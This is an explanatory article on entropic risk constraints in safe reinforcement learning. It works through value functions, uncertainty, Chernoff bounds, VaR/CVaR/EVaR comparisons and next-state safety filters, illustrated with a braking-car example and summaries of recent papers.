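# Entropic risk constraints in safe reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics

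## Safe reinforcement learning, unknown dynamics and the entropic risk measure

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the outcomes of earlier ones. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep the system it controls, such as a vehicle, a robot arm or a chemical reactor, out of states that do damage. An entropic risk constraint is one way to express this requirement mathematically. It caps the entropic risk of a cost, which is calculated by averaging the exponential of the cost and then taking a logarithm to return to the original units. Exponentials grow quickly, so rare large costs count for much more than in a plain average. The cap must hold even though the designer rarely knows exactly how the system responds to a command and must rely on data or a range of plausible models.

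### The basic terms

The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. For a car approaching a parked lorry, these could be the car's position, heading and speed. The action, u, is what the controller can choose, such as how hard to brake. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The transition dynamics are the law that turns a state and an action into the next state. *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2025) writes this law as x⁺ = f(x, u, ω), where x⁺ is the next state and ω is a random disturbance. A system like this, whose next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, is a Markov decision process.

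The immediate cost c(x) measures how unsafe x is and is never negative. It might be zero while the car is well clear of the lorry and large when they collide. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later costs, so the cost k steps ahead has weight γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps away counts at about 35% of its full cost.

The safety value function V(x) is the expected discounted sum of all future safety costs if the car starts in x and follows a given policy. A car doing 80 km/h ten metres from the lorry has a high V although it has hit nothing yet. This function has nothing to do with the trip the car is supposed to make, or with the reward for making it. V also satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

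V(x) = c(x) + γ E[V(x⁺)]

The value of a state is its own cost plus the discounted average value of the next state. If the car is still clear, so that c(x) = 0, and the next state has value 10 or 0 with equal probability, then with a discount factor of 0.9, V(x) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

### Noise and ignorance

The next state can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that is drawn anew at every step, such as a gust of wind or a patch of grit. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the dynamics. For example, a particular car's brakes have a fixed strength, but the designer does not know what it is.

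The standard illustration of the difference between ignorance and noise is a biased coin, which *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses. Someone who flips it many times learns the probability of heads ever more precisely, but the next flip stays as random as before. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives an example closer to control, in which a designer builds an agent to play an arcade game without knowing which one. Not knowing the rules is ignorance, but if the game is Tetris, the shape of the next piece is noise, which studying the rules cannot remove. In methods that learn a model of the environment, the ignorance is about the transition and reward functions and shrinks as the agent gathers data, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023).

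Lederer and colleagues represent uncertainty about the dynamics with a model distribution F, a probability distribution over the dynamics the system might have. F can be a distribution over a few unknown parameters, such as brake strength. It can also come from Gaussian process regression, which fits a distribution over functions to data, or from a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. They assume that F is known, and they consider this assumption mild because many modelling methods produce such a distribution. Producing a correct F is harder, though, and every probability that follows depends on F.

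The difference matters most over repeated steps. Gusts tend to average out over many stops, but weak brakes affect every stop. If there is a 1% chance that this car's brakes are bad, there is a 1% chance that all its stops are bad and a 99% chance that none are.

### Why a limit on expected cost lets disasters through

The usual framework for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode (one complete run) at or below a limit d. Suppose one car scrapes the kerb on every trip, at a cost of 1, and another drives perfectly on 99 trips out of 100 but hits a lorry on the remaining one, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, so both satisfy the constraint when d = 1.

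*SteinGate* (2026) goes beyond expected cost on the grounds that a policy can meet the limit by averaging rare catastrophes with many safe runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature. Even if the designer sets a high penalty for overheating and caps the expected penalty, the process can still overheat in individual runs.

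Lowering d does little to fix this. A ceiling of 0.1 would cut the second car's crashes to one trip in a thousand, but it would also limit the first car to touching the kerb once in ten trips, because the ceiling applies only to the product of probability and size.

High confidence about the dynamics does not rule out costly individual trajectories either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of drawing candidate models, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost under the ceiling d. This probability accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics, but the expected cost is still an average over noise. The paper states that individual trajectories may exceed d, so an agent that almost certainly satisfies its constraint can still crash occasionally.

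Expected cost is still a suitable measure when costs are small and frequent, as with wear or fuel, because the average is what matters there, but it fails when a single large cost is unacceptable.

### Exponential disutility and its certainty equivalent

The economists' way to express a dislike of large losses is to average how bad the costs are, where badness grows faster than the cost itself. The exponential version, for a cost c, is

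ℓ(c) = (exp(βc) − 1) / β

where β > 0 is the risk-aversion parameter. (It is the exponential utility function of economics with the sign turned round, since utility measures how good a reward is.) For small costs ℓ(c) is close to c. For large ones it takes off: at β = 0.05, a cost of 100 is nearly 2,900 times as bad as a cost of 1.

Averages of ℓ have no readable unit, so the next step converts them back into cost. The certainty equivalent of a random cost C is the sure cost m that is exactly as bad as C, which means ℓ(m) = E[ℓ(C)]. The constants −1 and 1/β appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is exp(βm) = E[exp(βC)], and taking natural logarithms gives the entropic risk:

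R_β[C] = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)]

The entropic risk measure uses an exponential, rather than a square or a cube, because of how it treats a fixed added cost. If the cost of every outcome rises by k, it seems reasonable that the certainty equivalent should also rise by k. The exponential has this property because exp(βk) factors out of the expectation, and under risk aversion it is the only function that has it. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, credit this result to de Finetti. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) gives the reinforcement-learning form of the argument, for rewards.

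The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, ℓ″(c)/ℓ′(c), measures the strength of risk aversion at a cost level c. For the exponential, it equals β everywhere, so someone with this attitude takes the same gambles whether they have already lost nothing or nearly everything. Economists often find that implausible for people and their wealth, but it is convenient for a controller because damage already done does not change how carefully it treats the next step.

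### From the mean to the worst case

For small β, a series expansion shows what the formula does. The average E[exp(βC)] is 1 + βE[C] + (β²/2)E[C²] plus smaller terms. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β leaves

R_β[C] ≈ E[C] + (β/2) Var[C]

so a slightly risk-averse controller pays attention to the mean and adds a charge for variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, derive the equivalent for rewards, where the variance term carries a minus sign. For a normally distributed cost the formula is exact at every β. For other costs the dropped terms involve skewness and higher moments, and those are what a rare disaster consists of.

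The entropic risk R_β[C] approaches the mean cost as β falls to 0, and the worst case, the largest cost with nonzero probability, as β grows without bound. In between, it increases with β, strictly so unless the cost is constant. The mean and the worst case also bound the risk. The exponential is convex, so E[exp(βC)] is at least exp(βE[C]), and hence R_β[C] is at least the mean. The average of exp(βC) cannot exceed its largest value, so R_β[C] is at most the worst case.

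The car that crashes once in a hundred trips has a cost of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the mean cost is 1 and the variance is 99. At β = 0.05, the formula gives 20 × log(0.99 + 0.01 × e⁵) = 20 × log(2.474), or about 18.1.

| β | Mean + (β/2) × variance | Entropic risk | Reweighted chance of the crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.7% |
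| 0.05 | 3.5 | 18.1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50.5 | 95.4 | almost 100% |

At β = 0.05, a 1-in-100 chance of a cost of 100 is as bad as a guaranteed cost of 18.1. The kerb-scraping car has an entropic risk of exactly 1 at every β, because its cost never varies. A cap of 2 at β = 0.05 therefore allows the car that scrapes the kerb and rules out the one that crashes. No cap on the mean could separate them, because both have a mean cost of 1. At β = 0.01, the same cap of 2 allows both. The strictness of an entropic constraint therefore depends on β, and a small β makes it close to the expected-cost constraint it was supposed to replace.

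The table also shows that the variance formula is accurate only while β times the largest cost is well below 1. At β = 0.05, that product is 5 and the formula is off by a factor of five.

The last column explains the word "entropic". There is a second, equivalent definition, which Föllmer (2026), in *Entropic Risk Measures on Wiener Space*, states for financial positions. In terms of cost it reads

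R_β[C] = the largest value, over all probability distributions Q, of E_Q[C] − (1/β) H(Q|P)

Here P is the original distribution, and the relative entropy H(Q|P) measures how far Q departs from P and is zero only when they agree. An imagined opponent may replace P with a more pessimistic Q but incurs a penalty, which for a given change shrinks as β rises. The opponent's best choice reweights each outcome in proportion to exp(βC). At β = 0.05 this raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 60%. The expected cost under Q is then 60, and subtracting the penalty of 41.9 leaves 18.1. Limiting entropic risk therefore also gives some protection against errors in the probabilities, and β sets how much.

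### Properties

Several facts about R_β recur in work on safety constraints. Föllmer and Knispel prove or cite all of them, in terms of capital requirements for banks.

- It is monotone. If one cost is never larger than another, its entropic risk is not larger either. An upper bound on a cost therefore gives an upper bound on its risk.
- It shifts with constants: R_β[C + k] = R_β[C] + k. Costs that are already certain can move in and out of the brackets.
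- It is convex: the risk of a mixture of two costs is at most the same mixture of their risks. Spreading exposure therefore does not raise risk. At β = 0.05, bearing half of each of two independent 1-in-100 hazards has an entropic risk of 4.2, against 18.1 for bearing one of them whole, although the mean is 1 both ways.
- It is not scale-invariant. Doubling a cost more than doubles its risk, unless the cost is constant. The exact rule is R_β[λC] = λ R_{λβ}[C] for any λ > 0, so at β = 0.05 a 1-in-100 chance of a cost of 200 has risk 2 × 54.0 = 108.

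The last of these means that β has a unit, one over the unit of cost. An engineer who switches from euros to cents multiplies every cost by 100 and has to divide β by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk. A value such as β = 0.1 cannot be interpreted without knowing how large the costs are. The finance literature calls a convex risk measure "coherent" if it scales in proportion to the costs. Entropic risk is the standard example of a measure that is convex but not coherent.

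For independent costs, the entropic risk of the sum equals the sum of the entropic risks. At β = 0.05, two independent 1-in-100 hazards of size 100 have a combined entropic risk of 36.2, about a third of the 108 for a single 1-in-100 hazard of size 200. The rule does not apply to costs that stem from the same cause, such as one set of weak brakes, because they are not independent.

Entropic risk also depends only on the cost's probability distribution. A 1% chance of a crash from gusts and a 1% chance from bad brakes give the same R_β for a single stop, but their consequences over a hundred stops are quite different.

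The entropic risk can also be infinite. If the probability of very large costs does not fall fast enough as the costs grow, E[exp(βC)] diverges for every positive β. The risk is always finite when costs are bounded.

Value-at-risk, the most widely used risk measure in banking, is a quantile, the cost that an outcome exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. At the 5% level it is 0 for the crashing car, because the car crashes on only 1% of trips. Föllmer and Knispel say that its main defects include ignoring rare extreme losses and sometimes penalising diversification.

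### Where the idea comes from

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the exponential criterion to sequential decision-making. They replaced the expected reward of a Markov decision process with its certainty equivalent under constant risk aversion, and gave separate procedures for finite and infinite horizons. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz regard this as the first work in the field, and note that "risk-sensitive" has since often been used to mean that a method uses entropic risk. Control engineers adopted the criterion almost immediately. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, recount that Jacobson studied the continuous case, using linear systems with Gaussian noise and an exponential of the usual quadratic cost. Later researchers found links to H-infinity control, which designs for the worst disturbance of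 a given size, and to differential games, in which the disturbance is an opposing player. These links are less surprising given that the second definition of R_β also involves a pessimistic opponent.

Most of this research puts entropic risk in the objective. Nass and colleagues, for example, train policies to optimise it directly. In a simulated investment problem with 30 assets, raising the risk aversion from 0.1 to 10 narrowed the spread of returns and lowered their average. Under a safety constraint, the agent instead maximises expected reward while keeping the entropic risk of a separate safety cost below a set limit.

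### Signs, and where the limit goes

Notation varies between authors. From here on, C is a cost, so larger values are worse, β is positive, and R_β[C] = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)]. The usual objective for a reward X is to maximise −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)]. Setting X = −C turns this into −R_β[C], so maximising it is the same as minimising R_β[C]. In *Particle Value Functions*, a cautious agent has a negative β. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use β for the discount factor and γ for risk aversion, the reverse of the usage here. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) note in a footnote to *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that the field has no agreed sign for β.

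A designer can apply the limit in two places, one of which is the next state. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the condition R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ, which caps the entropic risk of the safety value one step ahead. A controller can check this condition before every action. For the car, this means checking whether the next second could plausibly leave it somewhere dangerous. The expectation inside R_β runs over both the noise and the model distribution F, so the condition accounts for both gusts and uncertainty about the brakes.

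The other option is to constrain the whole trajectory, so that the entropic risk of an episode's total cost, R_β[c(x₀) + c(x₁) + …], must not exceed a budget. The course notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) use this same quantity as an objective to minimise. Because the constraint applies to the entire drive, a risky second early on can be acceptable if the rest is calm enough.

Bahrami and colleagues study a recursive variant for rewards that replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with the entropic risk measure. In terms of cost, it is V(x) = c(x) + γ R_β[V(x⁺)], so the risk aversion compounds from step to step. Lederer and colleagues keep V as an ordinary expected sum, and their next-state condition applies the exponential only once, to the next transition.

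## What a limit on entropic risk says about the probability of failure

A limit on entropic risk, whether for the next state or a whole episode, caps a number measured in units of cost. A designer usually wants to limit the probability of failure instead, for example so that the car hits the lorry on at most one trip in a thousand. An inequality called the Chernoff bound converts the first kind of limit into the second.

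### The Chernoff step

Let C be any random cost, and let failure mean that C reaches a limit L. The indicator I equals 1 when C ≥ L and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of failure. For every β > 0,

I ≤ exp(β(C − L))

If C is at least L, the exponent is zero or more and the right-hand side is at least 1. If C is below L, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is still positive. Averaging both sides preserves the inequality:

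P(C ≥ L) ≤ E[exp(β(C − L))] = exp(−βL) E[exp(βC)]

By the definition of entropic risk, E[exp(βC)] is the same as exp(βR_β[C]), so

P(C ≥ L) ≤ exp(β(R_β[C] − L))

Lederer and colleagues apply the same steps to the next state's safety value instead of C and show that their safety filter fails with probability at most exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)).

The derivation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The car that crashes on one trip in a hundred, at a cost of 100, has an entropic risk of 18.1 at β = 0.05. The bound on its chance of a crash is exp(0.05 × (18.1 − 100)), which is 1.7%, compared with the true value of 1%.

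A single cap on entropic risk also bounds the probability of exceeding any cost threshold above the cap. If R_β[C] ≤ ξ, the probability that C exceeds ξ by k or more is at most exp(−βk). The probability of exceeding the cap by 3/β or more is therefore at most 5%, and by 4.6/β or more at most about 1%.

### Why a larger β can give a worse guarantee

If the cost is normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the variance formula is exact and R_β[C] = 4 + β/2. With a limit of 7, the bound is exp(β²/2 − 3β).

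| β | Entropic risk | Bound on P(C ≥ 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 1 |

The true probability is 0.00135, so even the best bound is about eight times too high. The bound reaches 1 at β = 6 and exceeds 1 for larger β, so it is useless there.

Raising β multiplies the gap between the limit and the risk by a larger factor, which helps, but it also raises the risk and so narrows the gap. At β = 6 the risk equals the limit and the gap is zero. The best β is the one at which the pessimistic reweighting by exp(βC) raises the mean cost to the limit. For this Gaussian the reweighted mean is 4 + β, which reaches the limit of 7 at β = 3.

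Lederer and colleagues remark that the probability of safety increases with β, which is true as long as the system still meets the same cap. With a cap of 5.5, the guaranteed bound on the probability of failure falls from 0.22 at β = 1 to 0.011 at β = 3, but above β = 3 this Gaussian cost no longer meets the cap. The designer could raise the cap to 6 and use β = 4, but the bound would then rise to 0.018.

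If the limit L is the worst possible cost, the entropic risk can never exceed it, and a larger β always tightens the bound. For the crashing car with L = 100, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 exp(−100β), which falls towards the true probability of 1% as β grows.

### Chance constraints and three kinds of value-at-risk

A chance constraint directly limits the probability of failure by requiring that the cost C satisfy P(C > L) ≤ δ. This is equivalent to requiring that the value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest number t for which P(C ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ, be at most L.

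Most designers want to keep the probability of failure at or below δ, but this constraint is hard to optimise. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) explain in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that simulation may be the only way to check it, which takes many samples when δ is small. The set of acceptable decisions may also not be convex, so a search can get stuck in a poor solution. A common remedy is to use a stricter constraint that is easier to handle.

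Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share δ of outcomes. At the 1% level, for 10,000 trips, it is the average cost of the 100 worst. The usual formula is

CVaR_δ[C] = the smallest value, over all t, of t + (1/δ) E[max(C − t, 0)]

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) comes from the Chernoff bound. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced it as the tightest upper bound on VaR and CVaR that the Chernoff inequality can give. To derive it, require the Chernoff bound to be no larger than δ, take logarithms and divide by β:

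R_β[C] + (1/β) log(1/δ) ≤ L

For a fixed β, this is an ordinary entropic constraint with the cap set at L − (1/β) log(1/δ). Since the bound is valid for every positive β, the designer may use whichever makes the left-hand side smallest. That smallest value is the EVaR:

EVaR_δ[C] = the smallest value, over all β > 0, of R_β[C] + (1/β) log(1/δ)

(Strictly, EVaR is an infimum over β, since sometimes no single β attains it.) An entropic constraint with the best β is therefore an EVaR constraint, and one with any other β is stricter than necessary for the same δ. In investment, *Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (2022) treats minimising EVaR as simply a way of choosing the risk-aversion parameter. In sequential decisions, *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) finds the best policy for each β and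 then picks the β that gives the best EVaR.

*Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives formulas for all three measures when the cost is Gaussian. Each is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. At the 1% level the multiples are 2.33, 2.67 and 3.03, where the last is the square root of 2 log(100). The table applies these formulas to the same Gaussian cost. Its last column gives the true probability of exceeding the limit when a Gaussian cost only just satisfies the constraint.

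| Measure | Value at the 1% level | Best bound on P(C ≥ 7) | True chance of failure when the 1% constraint is just met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaR | 6.33 | 0.00135 (exact) | 1% |
| CVaR | 6.67 | 0.0035 | 0.38% |
| EVaR | 7.03 | 0.011 | 0.12% |

At the 1% level, this cost satisfies a limit of 7 on VaR or CVaR but narrowly violates the same limit on EVaR, although the true chance of failure is only 0.135%.

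The gap can be wider for other distributions. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* derives explicit EVaR formulas for several, including the gamma, Laplace and Poisson. For an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1, the VaR, CVaR and EVaR at the 1% level are 4.61, 5.61 and 7.64. A cost that just meets the EVaR constraint therefore fails about once in 2,000 times, well below the guaranteed upper bound of once in 100.

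### Why the values come in this order

CVaR is never below VaR because it averages the costs from that quantile upwards. EVaR is higher still because the first line of the Chernoff derivation replaces the indicator, a step from 0 to 1, with an exponential curve that lies above it. Other curves would work too, and Nemirovski and Shapiro consider all those that are convex, non-decreasing, never negative and equal to 1 at the limit. The tightest is a hinge, max(0, 1 + (C − L)/t), which is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line. Choosing the best t for the hinge gives exactly the CVaR constraint. Since exp(z) is never less than 1 + z, the exponential lies on or above the hinge, so its bound is looser.

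The imagined opponent who makes the probabilities more pessimistic leads to the same order. For EVaR, the opponent faces a fixed limit on relative entropy instead of a penalty. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) describes EVaR, for rewards, as the lowest expected value over all distributions Q whose relative entropy H(Q|P) is at most log(1/δ). For CVaR, the opponent may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/δ. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of these factors under Q, so it is at most log(1/δ) for any Q that CVaR allows, and EVaR allows that Q too. The opponent can therefore do at least as much damage under EVaR as under CVaR.

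Because VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR, a system that satisfies the EVaR constraint also satisfies the corresponding VaR and CVaR constraints, and hence the chance constraint. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail risk in planning and control, sets out this implication and notes that EVaR approaches the mean as δ approaches 1 and the worst case as δ approaches 0.

### The case for exponential moments

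CVaR is tighter and also convex, so the main advantage of the exponential is that it is easier to compute. Suppose the total cost C is the sum of 20 independent costs, each with ten possible values. The exponential of a sum is a product, so E[exp(βC)] is the product of 20 separate averages, which takes 200 terms. CVaR does not factorise this way, and calculating it exactly by listing the combinations would involve 10²⁰ of them. Ahmadi-Javid shows that a broad class of optimisation problems is intractable with CVaR but efficiently solvable with EVaR.

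Nemirovski and Shapiro measured how much profit this convenience gives up in a test problem with 64 risky assets and cash. The task was to maximise the profit that a portfolio would reach with at least 95% probability. The exponential method guaranteed a profit of 5.86%, and the portfolio fell short in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, a twenty-fifth of the permitted rate. When they set the method's permitted risk to 30%, the guaranteed profit rose to 6.89% and the simulated failure rate was 4.3%. The best possible profit was no higher than 7.99%. This kind of tuning recovers much of the loss, but it requires enough simulated failures to estimate how often they occur, which is difficult when the permitted risk is very small.

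Entropic risk also suits decisions made over time because it has the tower property, meaning that the risk of a cost equals the risk of its conditional risk. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end of an episode one step at a time. Hau and colleagues cite a proof that, among measures that depend only on the cost's distribution, entropic risk is the only one with this property (the mean and the worst case are its two extremes). CVaR lacks the property, so to optimise the CVaR of a whole episode step by step, an algorithm has to add a continuous variable to the state, which makes the problem much larger. EVaR lacks it too, but Hau and colleagues optimise EVaR by solving a series of entropic problems, one for each β in a set.

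An entropic cap also limits the probability of extreme costs more tightly than a VaR or CVaR constraint does. Suppose the limit is 7, δ is 1% and costs are never negative. A VaR constraint allows a cost of 14, or even 14,000, with a probability of 1%. A CVaR constraint allows a cost of 14 with a probability of up to 0.5%, and the permitted probability falls only in inverse proportion to the cost. The matching entropic cap at β = 3 is 5.46, which limits the probability of a cost of 14 to less than one in a hundred billion.

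EVaR also depends on ordinary outcomes. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti give an example in which every cost below the quantile falls by the same amount while the tail stays the same. EVaR falls, but VaR and CVaR do not change. This is a clear advantage for an investor, but less obviously an advantage for a safety constraint, because the constraint then allows slightly worse accidents when ordinary trips improve.

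### Units and scale

Hau and colleagues think people rarely use entropic risk in practice because β has to be matched to the unit of cost. If β stays fixed, measuring cost in cents instead of dollars can change which of two options a person prefers.

EVaR does not have this problem. If all costs are multiplied by λ, the β found by the search is divided by λ, and the EVaR is multiplied by λ. EVaR is therefore coherent, like CVaR, and its only parameter, δ, is a probability that a designer can interpret without knowing the unit of cost. A fixed β is simpler to compute with because it requires only one exponential average and no search.

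### Heavy tails

The strong control over extremes has a price. If a cost's tail falls more slowly than an exponential, its entropic risk is infinite at every positive β. Its EVaR is then infinite too, and the Chernoff bound gives no information about it. (An exponential tail is the borderline case, where the risk is finite only below a critical β.)

Suppose a cost is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Its mean is 1.5, and at the 1% level its VaR is 4.64 and its CVaR is 6.96. But its entropic risk is infinite, so it violates every entropic constraint. CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, and VaR is finite even when the mean is not.

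The asset returns in Nemirovski and Shapiro's test problem were weighted sums of independent log-normal variables, which have infinite exponential moments for positive β. They replaced each log-normal variable with a discrete one that took about 138 values on average, always rounding down. Rounding down is safe for a return because it understates the profit. A cost would have to be rounded up, which is impossible if its tail is unbounded because no finite value lies above the whole tail.

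In many control problems the cost is bounded, so its entropic risk is finite. The bound may be artificial, however. Capping the recorded cost of a crash at 100 keeps the entropic risk finite, but it also gives a dented bumper and a death the same cost if both reach the cap.

Under any risk measure, relying on a very small δ requires knowing the tail of the distribution well, and few designers do. The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* call a confidence level of 0.999 meaningless unless one is sure about the distribution's tails.

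### What recent safe-learning work uses instead

Most recent work on tail constraints in reinforcement learning uses CVaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits the CVaR of the total cost because CVaR is sensitive to extreme outcomes and heavy tails. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does the same for a robot that incurs a cost when it comes too close to an obstacle, so that it can learn from near misses.

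**Spectral risk measures** generalise CVaR. They are weighted averages of a cost's quantiles, with weights that never decrease towards the worst outcomes. CVaR gives every outcome in the tail the same weight, while others give worse outcomes more weight. Earlier methods for constraining these measures guaranteed only a local optimum, even for CVaR. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents a method and proves that it converges to an optimal policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In simulations of larger, continuous problems, which the proof does not cover, the method earned the highest reward among those that met the constraints.

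They also compared risk measures on a navigation task, using settings that gave similar cost rates. The policies trained under CVaR had the widest gap between the median and the 99th percentile of cost. They attribute this to CVaR weighting all outcomes in the tail equally. The result gives some support to measures that put extra weight on the worst outcomes. Entropic risk also does this, but it is not a spectral measure and the comparison did not include it.

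**Extreme-value constraints** are designed to cope with the shortage of data about disasters. Above a high enough threshold, the tails of many distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fit this distribution to the costs above a threshold and require an extreme quantile of the fitted tail to stay below the limit. The fit can represent a tail that falls as a power of the cost, for which entropic risk would be infinite.

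In Gao and colleagues' simulations with a cost limit of 25, the method kept the average cost within the limit once it had converged, and its rewards were comparable to those of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard method that limits expected cost. A competing method that estimates CVaR from a Gaussian approximation exceeded the limit on two tasks. These training curves show average costs, so they are weak evidence about the tail. The method uses the expected cost as its threshold, which is not very high, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not much larger than ordinary ones.

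Moment-based constraints avoid estimating the tail. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) argue that CVaR estimates become unstable at strict levels because they use so few trajectories, only two in every hundred at the 2% level. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of failure from the mean and variance alone. The bound holds for every distribution with a finite variance, which makes it very loose. For the Gaussian cost with mean 4, it gives upper bounds of 10% on the chance of reaching 7 and 13.95 on the 1% value-at-risk.

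Canary was compared with a CVaR version of CPO on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each. The aim was to keep the probability of exceeding the cost limit at or below 2%.

| Task | Method | Probability of exceeding the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking robot with a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
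| Navigation around hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Crossing an icy lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was at least as reliable on every task, but its reward was about 30% to 40% lower. The results show that a constraint that is tighter in theory can be less reliable in practice if the agent has to estimate it from few examples.

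Tangri and Calliess also warn about Gaussian approximations. On the battery task, the limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, so a Gaussian tail gives a violation probability of around one in a billion. The actual rate was about two million times higher. The same error would affect an entropic constraint that replaced R_β with the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The tightest Chernoff bound computed this way for this task would be about 10⁻⁸, which is invalid because the true probability was roughly 0.002.

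A stricter measure may also fail to produce a safe policy. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The worst 10% of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most policies also exceeded the budget on average. On one task, CPO met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

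Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints, including two that used CVaR, on navigation tasks with dense hazards. In all four, stronger penalties drove the reward towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the tail of the cost within budget and kept the reward, including some that only limited expected cost to a lower budget. They suggest that control of the tail depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. None of the four families used an entropic constraint, but if this explanation is right, changing the risk measure would not have been enough on the navigation tasks.

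## Limiting the risk of the next state's value

The constraints in those experiments apply to the total cost of an episode, which a designer can check only by running whole episodes. Lederer and colleagues presented a next-state condition in a conference paper that avoids the need to run whole episodes. An extended journal version adds a test that can show when a guarantee is impossible.

### From unsafe states to a sub-level set

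The designer first divides the states into safe and unsafe. For the car, the unsafe states are those in which it touches the lorry. The designer then chooses the safety cost c(x) so that it is at least the cost threshold ĉ in every unsafe state.

The simplest choice is a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. Lederer and colleagues consider it valid but hard to learn from, because a cost that is flat almost everywhere gives a learning algorithm no information about which direction is safer. A cost that rises gradually as the car nears the lorry is easier to learn from. But it also raises V in harmless states close to the lorry, so the method may classify fewer states as safe.

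The safety value V(x) includes the state's own cost, and later costs cannot be negative. V is therefore at least ĉ in every unsafe state, so every state with V below ĉ is safe. The outer limit ξ̄ is chosen so that all states with V(x) ≤ ξ̄ are safe. These states form a sub-level set of V, and the aim is to keep the system inside it.

The idea comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer et al., 2022). If we replace the list of forbidden states with a cumulative cost, we can use standard reinforcement learning for most of the safety analysis.

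### Why a safe next state is not enough

A simpler rule would require only that the next state be safe with high probability. Suppose the car is ten metres from the lorry at 80 km/h and the controller acts every tenth of a second. Without braking, the car covers less than nine metres in the first four steps, so each of those steps satisfies the rule. At the fifth step, no action satisfies it. Even if the car had braked from the start at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it would still have hit the lorry within half a second.

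Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) call such states irrecoverable in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*. The system has not failed yet, but no sequence of actions can prevent failure. Their example is also a car, travelling fast on a slippery road.

One-step δ-safety excludes these states. A policy has this property on a set S of safe states if, for every x in S,

P(x⁺ is in S) ≥ 1 − δ

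The next state must be in S again, not merely somewhere safe, so a system starting in S is still in S after five steps with probability at least (1 − δ)⁵. The car above has zero probability of being in S after five steps, so S cannot contain its present state for any δ below 1.

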